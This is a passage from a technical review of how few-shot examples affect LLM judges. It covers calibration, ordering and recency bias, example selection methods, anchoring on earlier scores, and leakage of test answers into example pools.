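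The decline is small enough to be noise, though. *LINKAGE* gives three different zero-shot results for Mistral-7B on ANTIQUE with the same mix of eight references: 0.379 in the main comparison, 0.310 in the test above and 0.229 in the test of different mixes. The gain from examples varies too, from about 0.04 to 0.11. (The test of mixes also contradicts *LINKAGE*'s claim that an even list always does best. On ANTIQUE, a list weighted toward the best and worst grades reached 0.326, well above the even list's 0.229.)

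Still, Mistral-7B benefited in every version of the experiment. It gained 0.06 to 0.11 when models wrote most or all of the references, and 0.07 to 0.09 on TREC-DL-NF with four other mixes of references.

These gains also account for most of the method's published lead over ordinary scoring. On TREC-DL-NF, LINKAGE beats zero-shot scoring with the same reference list by 0.134 when LINKAGE has examples and by 0.016 when it doesn't. Ordinary scoring received no examples and might also have improved with them.

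Few-shot examples hardly helped GPT-3.5, whose correlation went from 0.432 to 0.433 on TREC-DL-NF and from 0.340 to 0.354 on ANTIQUE. The 0.433 is also the best result from three random draws of references. The other two draws gave 0.409 and 0.385, so the examples may have had no effect on GPT-3.5 or even made it slightly worse. Mistral-7B's lowest result in the same three draws was 0.452, still far above its zero-shot correlation.

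### Mixed results on 29 tasks

*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tests few-shot prompting much more broadly, on 29 tasks that include grading summaries, translations, reasoning steps and medical conversations. The few-shot prompt contained one example for each possible label, chosen from cases on which the human raters agreed. The paper measures agreement as the share of items on which the judge gave exactly the human label.

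| Judge | Average change, in points | Standard deviation across tasks | Tasks improved | Tasks made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +0.8 | 7.2 | 15 | 13 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +1.1 | 19.7 | 16 | 13 |
| Llama 3 70B | −1.4 | 8.5 | 13 | 16 |

The changes vary so much across the 29 tasks that none of the averages is clearly different from zero. Claude 3 Sonnet's small gain depends on one task, judging the fluency of summaries, where its agreement rose from 4.5% to 35.6%. Without that task, its average change would be −0.3 points.

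Mixtral's results changed the most. Adding examples raised its agreement with people on the coherence of one set of explanations from 39% to 86%, but lowered its agreement on the factual consistency of summaries from 69% to 12%. These changes probably have more to do with how the judge uses the rating scale for the answers than with how it ranks them. If people give nearly every summary a 5 and the examples lead the judge to give 4s instead, exact agreement falls sharply even if the ranking barely changes.

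A simple correction after judging supports this explanation. Van den Burg and colleagues used up to 100 human-graded items per task to learn which human label usually goes with each of the judge's labels, then converted the judge's verdicts to those labels, for example by turning every 4 into a 5. This raised Mixtral's few-shot agreement on factual consistency from 12% to 83%. Across the 29 tasks, it raised Claude 3 Sonnet's zero-shot agreement by about 10 points on average, while adding examples to the prompt raised it by 0.8 points.

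The comparison isn't quite fair, because the correction usually used more human grades. But in one medical task, the correction worked well with only one or two graded items per label.

Someone who needs correct grades should therefore try this kind of correction before adding examples, but it may not improve a ranking. After the correction, all three judges agreed with people on about 80% of the fluency grades, as we would expect if it simply gave nearly every summary the most common grade. The experiment also doesn't show whether examples improved the order of the answers, because exact agreement doesn't measure order.

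### Better instructions or examples?

A gain from examples may only mean that the zero-shot prompt was poor. To test for this, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) used two zero-shot prompts in *UDHRBench*, where judges decided whether answers from four chatbots were consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The minimal prompt told the judge to act as a human rights expert, and the detailed one added principles such as dignity and non-discrimination. The few-shot prompt added four labeled answers to the detailed prompt, two that complied with the Declaration and two that didn't.

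These are Cohen's kappas with the expert labels, calculated from the published counts:

| Judge | Minimal instructions | Detailed instructions | Detailed instructions and four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

The first three judges each graded 3,356 answers. Gemini graded 42 more answers correctly with examples than with detailed instructions alone, or about one answer in 80. GPT-4o-mini got 20 more right and Grok got 11 fewer. Raad and colleagues suggest that these judges didn't need examples because the models already contained enough information about human rights.

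Fanar, a model from Qatar, improved much more with examples, although detailed instructions had made it worse. It caught 26% of the violations with detailed instructions and 45% with examples, but its false alarms rose from 16 to 48. A safety filter blocked about a third of its requests, and the blocked requests differed somewhat between prompts, so its figures are less certain than the others.

Raad and colleagues conclude that examples mainly change how strict a judge is. Strictness matters for a yes-or-no verdict because a judge can rank the answers correctly and still accept too many or too few of them. Fanar's higher kappa therefore doesn't prove that it would rank the answers better.

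The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 9, and with examples they used more of the scale. That could break ties in a ranking. But the experts sorted the answers into categories rather than rating them, so it's unclear whether the judges' finer distinctions match human judgment.

Few-shot examples, like reference answers, increased the judges' agreement with one another more than their agreement with people. The kappa between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini rose from 0.69 to 0.77, a bigger change than in either judge's kappa with the experts. Fanar's kappas with the other three judges rose from 0.26–0.34 to 0.52–0.56.

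Even with the same examples, the judges differed in how strictly they labeled borderline cases. Experts had labeled 711 answers as partly consistent with the Declaration, and the judges had to label each one either consistent or inconsistent. For each judge, Raad and colleagues subtracted the percentage it labeled inconsistent from the percentage it labeled consistent. With the examples, the gap between the most lenient judge and the strictest fell from 106 points to 70, but the ranking of the four judges by leniency didn't change.

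### Dozens of examples

Models now accept far longer prompts than when few-shot prompting began, so a judge could be given a hundred examples instead of three. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, tested prompts with up to 128 examples. GPT-4o used a scale of 1 to 10 to score Llama 3 70B's solutions to 200 school mathematics problems. Each example contained another problem, a solution, and a score with reasons from an earlier zero-shot judgment.

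GPT-4o gave a solution the same score in two separate runs more often when the prompt contained more examples. Consistency hardly changed when the researchers added problems and solutions without judgments, so the improvement seems to have come from the scores and reasons in the examples, not just from seeing more similar problems.

To test whether the judgments had also improved, Song and colleagues showed GPT-4o its zero-shot and many-shot judgments of the same solution and asked which was better. It tended to prefer the many-shot ones. The comparison used no human ratings, so GPT-4o may have preferred them only because they looked more like what it usually writes.

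In Tiwari's experiment, Llama 3 8B almost always repeated its scores but still agreed poorly with people. This makes it difficult to accept Song and colleagues' argument that complete accuracy is hard to reach and that consistent scores may be enough for this kind of grading. The mathematics problems have known answers, so a better test would check whether more examples help GPT-4o score correct solutions higher than wrong ones.

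A hundred examples graded by people might work quite differently, because they could show the judge in some detail what standard people apply. They would also be expensive, because the judge has to process the whole prompt for every answer it scores. Song and colleagues' prompts with 128 examples averaged about 51,000 characters.

### Do stronger judges gain less?

Several of these results suggest that examples matter less for stronger judges. Mistral-7B gained much more than GPT-3.5, and *LINKAGE* attributes this to GPT-3.5's better understanding of instructions. In *UDHRBench*, the weakest judge, Fanar, gained the most.

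In the largest search through judge designs, however, an example in the prompt helped the larger models but hurt those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) combined 80 prompts with seven open-weight models and several other settings to make 4,480 judges. They compared each judge's choices with human votes on 400 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, then looked at which settings were most common among the 100 judges that agreed best with people.

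This count doesn't show how much the examples helped, and with only 400 votes, each judge's score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. But the count is hard to reconcile with a general rule that weak judges benefit most. The 29 tasks don't support such a rule either, because the task mattered far more than the judge. Mixtral's results varied by nearly 20 points from task to task, while the average changes for the three judges were within three points of each other.

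Mistral-7B may have gained so much when other small models didn't because the tasks differed. Choosing the better of two answers takes one sentence to explain, and an example adds a second question with two more answers, which a small model might confuse with the case it has to judge. Placing an answer in a list is a less familiar task, so one example could help more than the longer prompt hurts.

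Mistral-7B's results support this explanation. With examples, it did better than GPT-3.5 on both datasets, at 0.473 against 0.433 on TREC-DL-NF and 0.420 against 0.354 on ANTIQUE. The examples were about other questions, so they are unlikely to have supplied knowledge that the model lacked about these. Mistral-7B must already have been able to tell many of the good answers from the bad, and it probably did poorly without examples because it misapplied the instructions. Clearer instructions might have produced some of the same gain.

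Changes to the instructions can have larger effects than examples. When Badshah and Sajjad gave GPT-3.5 three examples for checking short factual answers, its macro-F1 rose by about 2%. Macro-F1 measures how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect answers, giving both groups equal weight. Without examples, GPT-3.5 had already scored between 0.86 and 0.95 on the same model's answers to four sets of questions, which left little room for improvement. Removing the request for an explanation lowered its agreement with people from a kappa of 0.95 to 0.72.

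On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-3.5 sometimes copied the reasoning in the examples when the question needed a different approach. Examples can therefore raise the average slightly while still causing new mistakes on cases that don't resemble them.

Advice about instructions doesn't carry over reliably between tasks either. In Salinas and colleagues' search, asking the judge for an explanation lowered its agreement with people. The format of the verdict mattered almost as much as the choice of model, and the best format had the judge score both answers from 0 to 10. If examples improve agreement, it's worth checking whether a different output format would improve it as much with a shorter prompt.

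Whether few-shot examples help seems to depend less on a judge's strength than on whether it can already do the task and apply the standard people use. Stronger judges usually need less help with the task, but they can still fail to apply an unusual standard, such as one company's rules for a good customer reply.

These experiments don't show how much examples help the strongest current judges. The newest comparison, *UDHRBench*, used small or fast models with little or no reasoning before the verdict. Frontier models follow instructions better, so they probably learn less about format or scale from examples. But they may also be better at working out a human standard from a few cases, so examples graded by people could help them more than they helped GPT-4.

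## How do the choice, order and scores of the examples matter?

The scores and order of the examples in a prompt can change a judge's verdict on an unrelated answer. In essay scoring, the effect was clear in GPT-3.5 and close to zero in GPT-4. This effect distorts a ranking most when different candidates are judged with different examples, because a shift shared by all candidates doesn't change their order. No method of choosing examples has consistently worked best.

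### The most common score and the last score

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found two biases in few-shot prompting when GPT-3 labeled film reviews as positive or negative after seeing four labeled reviews. The model favored the label that was most common among the examples (majority label bias) and the label that came last (recency bias). Recency bias could outweigh majority label bias. After three positive examples and then one negative, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 called nearly 90% of reviews negative, although half of them were positive. Changing only the order of one set of examples moved accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

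A judge's prompt can have the same shape. Here is an invented one, on a scale from 3 down to 0:

| Place | Question | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is a virus vs a bacterium? | "A bacterium is a living cell; a virus copies itself only inside a living cell." | 3 |
| 2 | What is weather vs climate? | "Weather is today's conditions; climate is the average over decades." | 3 |
| 3 | What is a fruit vs a vegetable? | "A fruit holds the seeds; a vegetable is another part of the plant." | 3 |
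| 4 | What is a comet vs an asteroid? | "Both are in space." | 0 |
| To be judged | What is wifi vs bluetooth? | "Bluetooth has a shorter range than Wi-Fi." | ? |

Suppose that without examples the judge would give this last answer a 2 with a probability of 40%, a 1 with 25%, a 3 with 20% and a 0 with 15%. Its most likely verdict is 2. If majority label bias triples the weight of a 3, from 20 to 60, the verdict becomes 3. If recency bias also multiplies the weight of the last example's score by five, the weight of a 0 rises from 15 to 75 and the verdict becomes 0. Moving the comet example to the top, so that a 3 comes last, changes the verdict back to 3. The multipliers are made up, but Zhao and colleagues saw this pattern in GPT-3.

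They measured the bias and divided it out. To measure it, they replaced the review with "N/A", which should be positive or negative with equal probability. In one prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. Dividing each label's probability by its value for "N/A" corrects for this bias. A review that GPT-3 rated positive with 60% probability then comes out slightly negative, because 0.60/0.618 is less than 0.40/0.382. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

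Calibrating with a neutral input is harder for an LLM judge. "N/A" is a neutral film review, but as an answer to a question it deserves a 0, so a low score for it isn't a sign of bias. In pairwise judging, two copies of the same answer would make a better neutral input. Either way, the user needs access to the model's probabilities.

### The same biases in essay scoring

Yoshida (2024), in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, looked for both biases in six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models scored 72 essays by learners of English on a five-point scale. Experts had graded a third of the essays high, a third medium and a third low. Yoshida tried every sequence of one, two or three example essays graded high, medium or low, and drew three sets of essays for each sequence.

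The table shows the effect of ending a three-example prompt with a high-scored essay instead of a low-scored one, with the number of each kind held constant. It converts Yoshida's regression coefficients back into points on the scale and into quadratically weighted kappa with the experts:

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | +0.27 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | +0.33 | +0.10 |
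| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | +0.38 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | −0.03 | +0.01 |

All three versions of GPT-3.5 shifted their scores about a third of a point toward the score of the last example, while GPT-4's scores hardly moved. Ending with a high score made the June version of GPT-3.5 worse, because it was already too generous without examples, but it helped the November version, which was too severe. Advice such as "end with a weak example" would have helped the June version and hurt the November one.

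Majority label bias is much less clear in these results. Yoshida reports it for GPT-3.5, but the January 2024 version gave higher scores when more of the examples had low scores, which is the opposite of this bias. Perhaps an average essay looks better after several bad ones.

Yoshida also found that well-chosen examples let some GPT-3.5 versions beat some GPT-4 versions. This result is less useful because the comparison uses the best of 39 example sequences, picked on the same 72 essays used to measure agreement, and some of those sequences would have done well by luck.

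### When a shift changes the ranking

Yoshida's kappa depends on whether the judge gives the correct grade, so any change in the judge's strictness affects it. But when a pointwise judge's scores are used to rank answers, raising or lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, unless scores hit the end of the scale or tie because they bunch on one value.

Pairwise judging has no such protection, because the labels in the examples are the same verdicts the judge has to give. If the last example has the verdict "B", recency bias pushes the judge toward whichever candidate comes second. Running each pair in both orders exposes this bias.

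The spread of the example scores can affect the order too. Jain, Keshava and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning*, gave a version of GPT-3 four scored summaries and had it score 1,536 others. They picked the four either at random or one from each quarter of the scale. These are Spearman correlations with human scores:

| Quality scored | Examples picked at random | One from each quarter of the scale |
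|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.476 | 0.497 |
| Factual consistency | 0.486 | 0.298 |
| Fluency | 0.366 | 0.397 |
| Relevance | 0.467 | 0.485 |

Three of the four differences are small, and different random draws moved the results by up to 0.07. The drop on factual consistency is much larger than that. People had given almost every summary a perfect or nearly perfect score for consistency, so random examples also had high scores. The examples with spread-out scores made bad summaries look common, and the judge moved its scores toward the middle of the scale. It then gave different scores to summaries that people considered equally accurate.

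An even spread may be safer for a reference list, but this result favors few-shot examples whose scores resemble the ones the judge will have to give. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a judge shown no scores below 0.3 has little basis for deciding which answers deserve one. When most answers are good but the purpose is to catch the few bad ones, including at least one bad example seems worth the risk.

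### Does order still matter for newer models?

Most of the evidence on newer models comes from general tasks rather than judging. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used news topics, exam questions and mathematics problems. For each task, they tested ten sets of examples in ten different orders each. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across different sets. For GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (2.3 points against 2.0). They tested no larger commercial model.

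Two points is about the size of many of the gains from few-shot prompting in the previous section. If a researcher tries one set of examples in one order and agreement rises by two points, a different order might have given no gain. Averaging over several sets and orders would show whether few-shot prompting helps in general.

One can also search for a good order. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 orders on separate labeled data, and for the classification tasks 16 to 32 were enough to reach 98% of the best order's accuracy. That figure slightly overstates the benefit of searching. If, for example, the best order scores 85% and a typical one 80%, the typical order already reaches 94% of the best accuracy. The best order also didn't carry over from one set of mathematics problems to another, so each new judging task would need its own search.

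Adding more examples may not remove the effect of order. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) confirms that order matters little on classification tasks with many examples, but finds that it still matters on reasoning tasks, where the examples contain worked steps. Either result could apply to a judge that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict.

### Copying the examples

A weak judge may repeat the scores in its examples without weighing the answer. *Towards Large Language Model driven Reference-less Translation Evaluation* (2024) found that models with no special training for scoring translations did this, and that their agreement with people was poor with or without examples.

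Copying can also affect the reasons a judge gives. In *TALEC* (2024), a method for teaching a judge a company's own criteria, judges imitated the wording of the examples and overlooked criteria. *TALEC* tried combining a few-shot verdict with a zero-shot one, since a judge that hasn't seen the examples can't copy them. The samples were small, so the benefit is uncertain, and combining verdicts at least doubles the number of judgments if the two come from separate calls.

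### An earlier score for the same answer

A number in the prompt can influence a judge more directly if it is a score for the answer being judged. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, which is unrelated to the anchor answers in earlier sections.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), GPT-4 scored summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single reply. Its coherence and consistency scores gave nearly the same information, with a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. Some of that correlation may come from a general impression of the summary, which would also affect scores given in separate calls, so the figure doesn't isolate the first score's influence on later ones.

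A second test isolates the effect of position more closely, because it changes only where one score appears. When GPT-3.5 scored coherence first, its Kendall's tau with experts was 0.400. When coherence came third or fourth, after scores for other qualities, tau was 0.359 or 0.368. The drop is real but modest. Scoring each quality in a separate call avoids it but takes four times as many calls.

A judge's own earlier score carries some information about the answer, so relying on it isn't always a mistake. Any movement toward a random score is pure anchoring, because that score carries no such information. Random scores would also harm a ranking more than a badly chosen example would. Suppose a judge moves a fifth of the way toward whatever earlier score it sees, and two answers deserve 7 and 6 out of 10. If the judge sees a random score of 2 with the first answer and 9 with the second, it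 gives them 6.0 and 6.6, reversing their order. A scored example of some other answer would have pushed both scores the same way and kept their order.

In practice, the risk arises in systems that pass scores along, for instance when a second judge reviews the first one's verdict. The second judge should receive the answer without the first judge's score, at least until it has given its own.

Judging several texts in one prompt falls between the two cases. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment on search results in which the relevance of earlier documents in a batch affected the judgments of later ones, more in some models than in others. The earlier documents then act like few-shot examples, though not deliberately selected ones, and shuffling the batch changes which documents come before each one.

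### Fixed, random or similar examples?

Researchers commonly pick examples from a pool of human-graded answers in one of three ways. They use the same set for every candidate answer, draw examples at random, or retrieve the graded answers most similar to the candidate. Retrieval usually turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and selects the graded answers whose embeddings are closest to the candidate's.

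Es (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a post by the software company Ragas, compares all three. Nine judges decided whether about 200 answers covered the points in an expert's notes. The figures are F1 scores, which combine how many passing answers a judge finds with how often its passes are right:

| Judge | No examples | Fixed | Random | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.0 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 66.1 |
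| Claude 4 Sonnet | 87.4 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 86.0 | 94.3 | 91.1 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 89.5 | 80.8 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.9 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6 | 82.4 | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| o3-mini | 87.4 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 91.4 |

Fixed examples worked best of the three for six judges, random ones for two and retrieved ones for one. On average, judges scored 85.9 with fixed examples, 84.7 with retrieved ones and 84.3 with random ones. With 200 answers, gaps that small could easily be chance, and a different fixed set might have done worse. Still, the extra work of retrieving examples brought no visible benefit here. The choice of judge mattered far more, since the same fixed examples raised o3-mini's score by 8 points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's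 by 9.

Retrieval did better in essay scoring. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, gave GPT-4 three scored essays as examples with each essay it graded. Using the three most similar essays consistently worked better than using random essays of varied quality, but they don't report how much better.

This is probably because similar essays tend to deserve similar scores, so a judge could do reasonably well by averaging the three scores in its prompt, without much reading. But retrieval gives each candidate different examples, so any bias toward the example scores also differs between candidates. This bias improves the ranking when the retrieved essays are similar to the candidate in quality, but adds noise that a fixed set would have avoided when they share only its topic or vocabulary.

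Chu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, argue that similarity alone is the wrong target. Their method, GUIDE, looks for boundary pairs, which are two answers that resemble each other but received different grades. For the question about viruses, such a pair might be:

- "A bacterium is a living cell. A virus copies itself only inside one." (3)
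- "A bacterium is a living cell. A virus isn't." (2)

Each example also comes with a model-written explanation of why it got that grade and not the one above or below. GUIDE tries 32 sets of 4 to 16 examples on separate validation data, keeps the best set, uses it to write better explanations, and repeats the process five times. The search costs about $5 to $8 per question, and the final set stays fixed for all candidates.

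The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the answers came from school physics, school chemistry and the training of mathematics teachers. This is the share of answers that received exactly the human grade:

| Answers | Ordinary fixed set | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 74% | 92% |
| Chemistry | 69% | 80% |
| Teacher training | 59% | 71% |

GUIDE also beat random and similarity-retrieved examples on all three. Its lead over BRIDGE, which searches in much the same way but ignores boundaries, is less certain. On the teachers' answers, GUIDE got 71% right and BRIDGE 66%, a difference of about nine answers in a test set of fewer than 200. Because GUIDE changes both the examples and the reasons attached to them, we can't tell from the results how much the boundary pairs contribute.

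GPT-4o-mini gained 11 to 18 points with GUIDE's examples but lost 5 to 9 in Es's comparison. One difference is that GUIDE's examples are graded answers to the same question the candidate answered, so they are in effect references with scores. *UDHRBench*, where the same model's results hardly changed, used one set of examples for many questions.

Research on search evaluation supports the same conclusion. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites a comparison by McKechnie and colleagues of seven ways to choose examples for judging whether documents are relevant to a query. Using many examples from the same query was the most reliable. They tested only one small Llama 3 model, and *LLMs as Assessors* notes that collecting examples for every query isn't practical for a large collection. The method suits an exam with ten questions and a thousand students much better than a chatbot that gets a new question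 each time.

### Keeping the examples out of the test

Researchers measure a judge's agreement with human rankings to predict how well it will judge answers that no person has graded. If a test answer also appears among the examples, the judge can copy its human score, and agreement on that answer then doesn't show how well the judge would do on new ones.

Using test answers as examples inflates a judge's measured accuracy only slightly when the set of examples is fixed. If 10 of 200 test answers are also examples, and the judge is right on all 10 instead of its usual 80%, its accuracy rises from 80% to 81%. The inflation can be much larger when examples are retrieved by similarity, because the most similar text to any answer is the answer itself. If the pool contains the test set, the judge will receive the correct score for every answer it grades. Xiao and colleagues exclude the essay being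 graded from the examples for this reason, and the annotation tool Potato does the same automatically.

Excluding the answer being judged from the example pool isn't always enough, because near-copies of it may remain. The pool may also contain other answers to the same question, from which the judge can learn about the subject. Including those answers is fair if graded answers to each question will also be available when the judge is in use. If the judge will have to grade answers to new questions, all the answers to a given question should go into either the example pool or the test set, not both.

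The problem can also arise gradually. LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples* describes a system that automatically inserts people's corrections into the judge's prompt. If a team later measures agreement on those corrected answers, it will see an improvement even if the judge is no better on other answers.

Choosing examples by their test results is a subtler form of leakage, because no test answer enters the prompt. If ten sets of examples are equally good, and chance moves the measured agreement of each by a standard deviation of two points, the best of the ten will appear about three points better than average, and this advantage will vanish on new answers. Chu and colleagues avoid this by splitting their graded answers into three parts. They take examples from the first, compare sets of examples on the second, and measure agreement once on the third.
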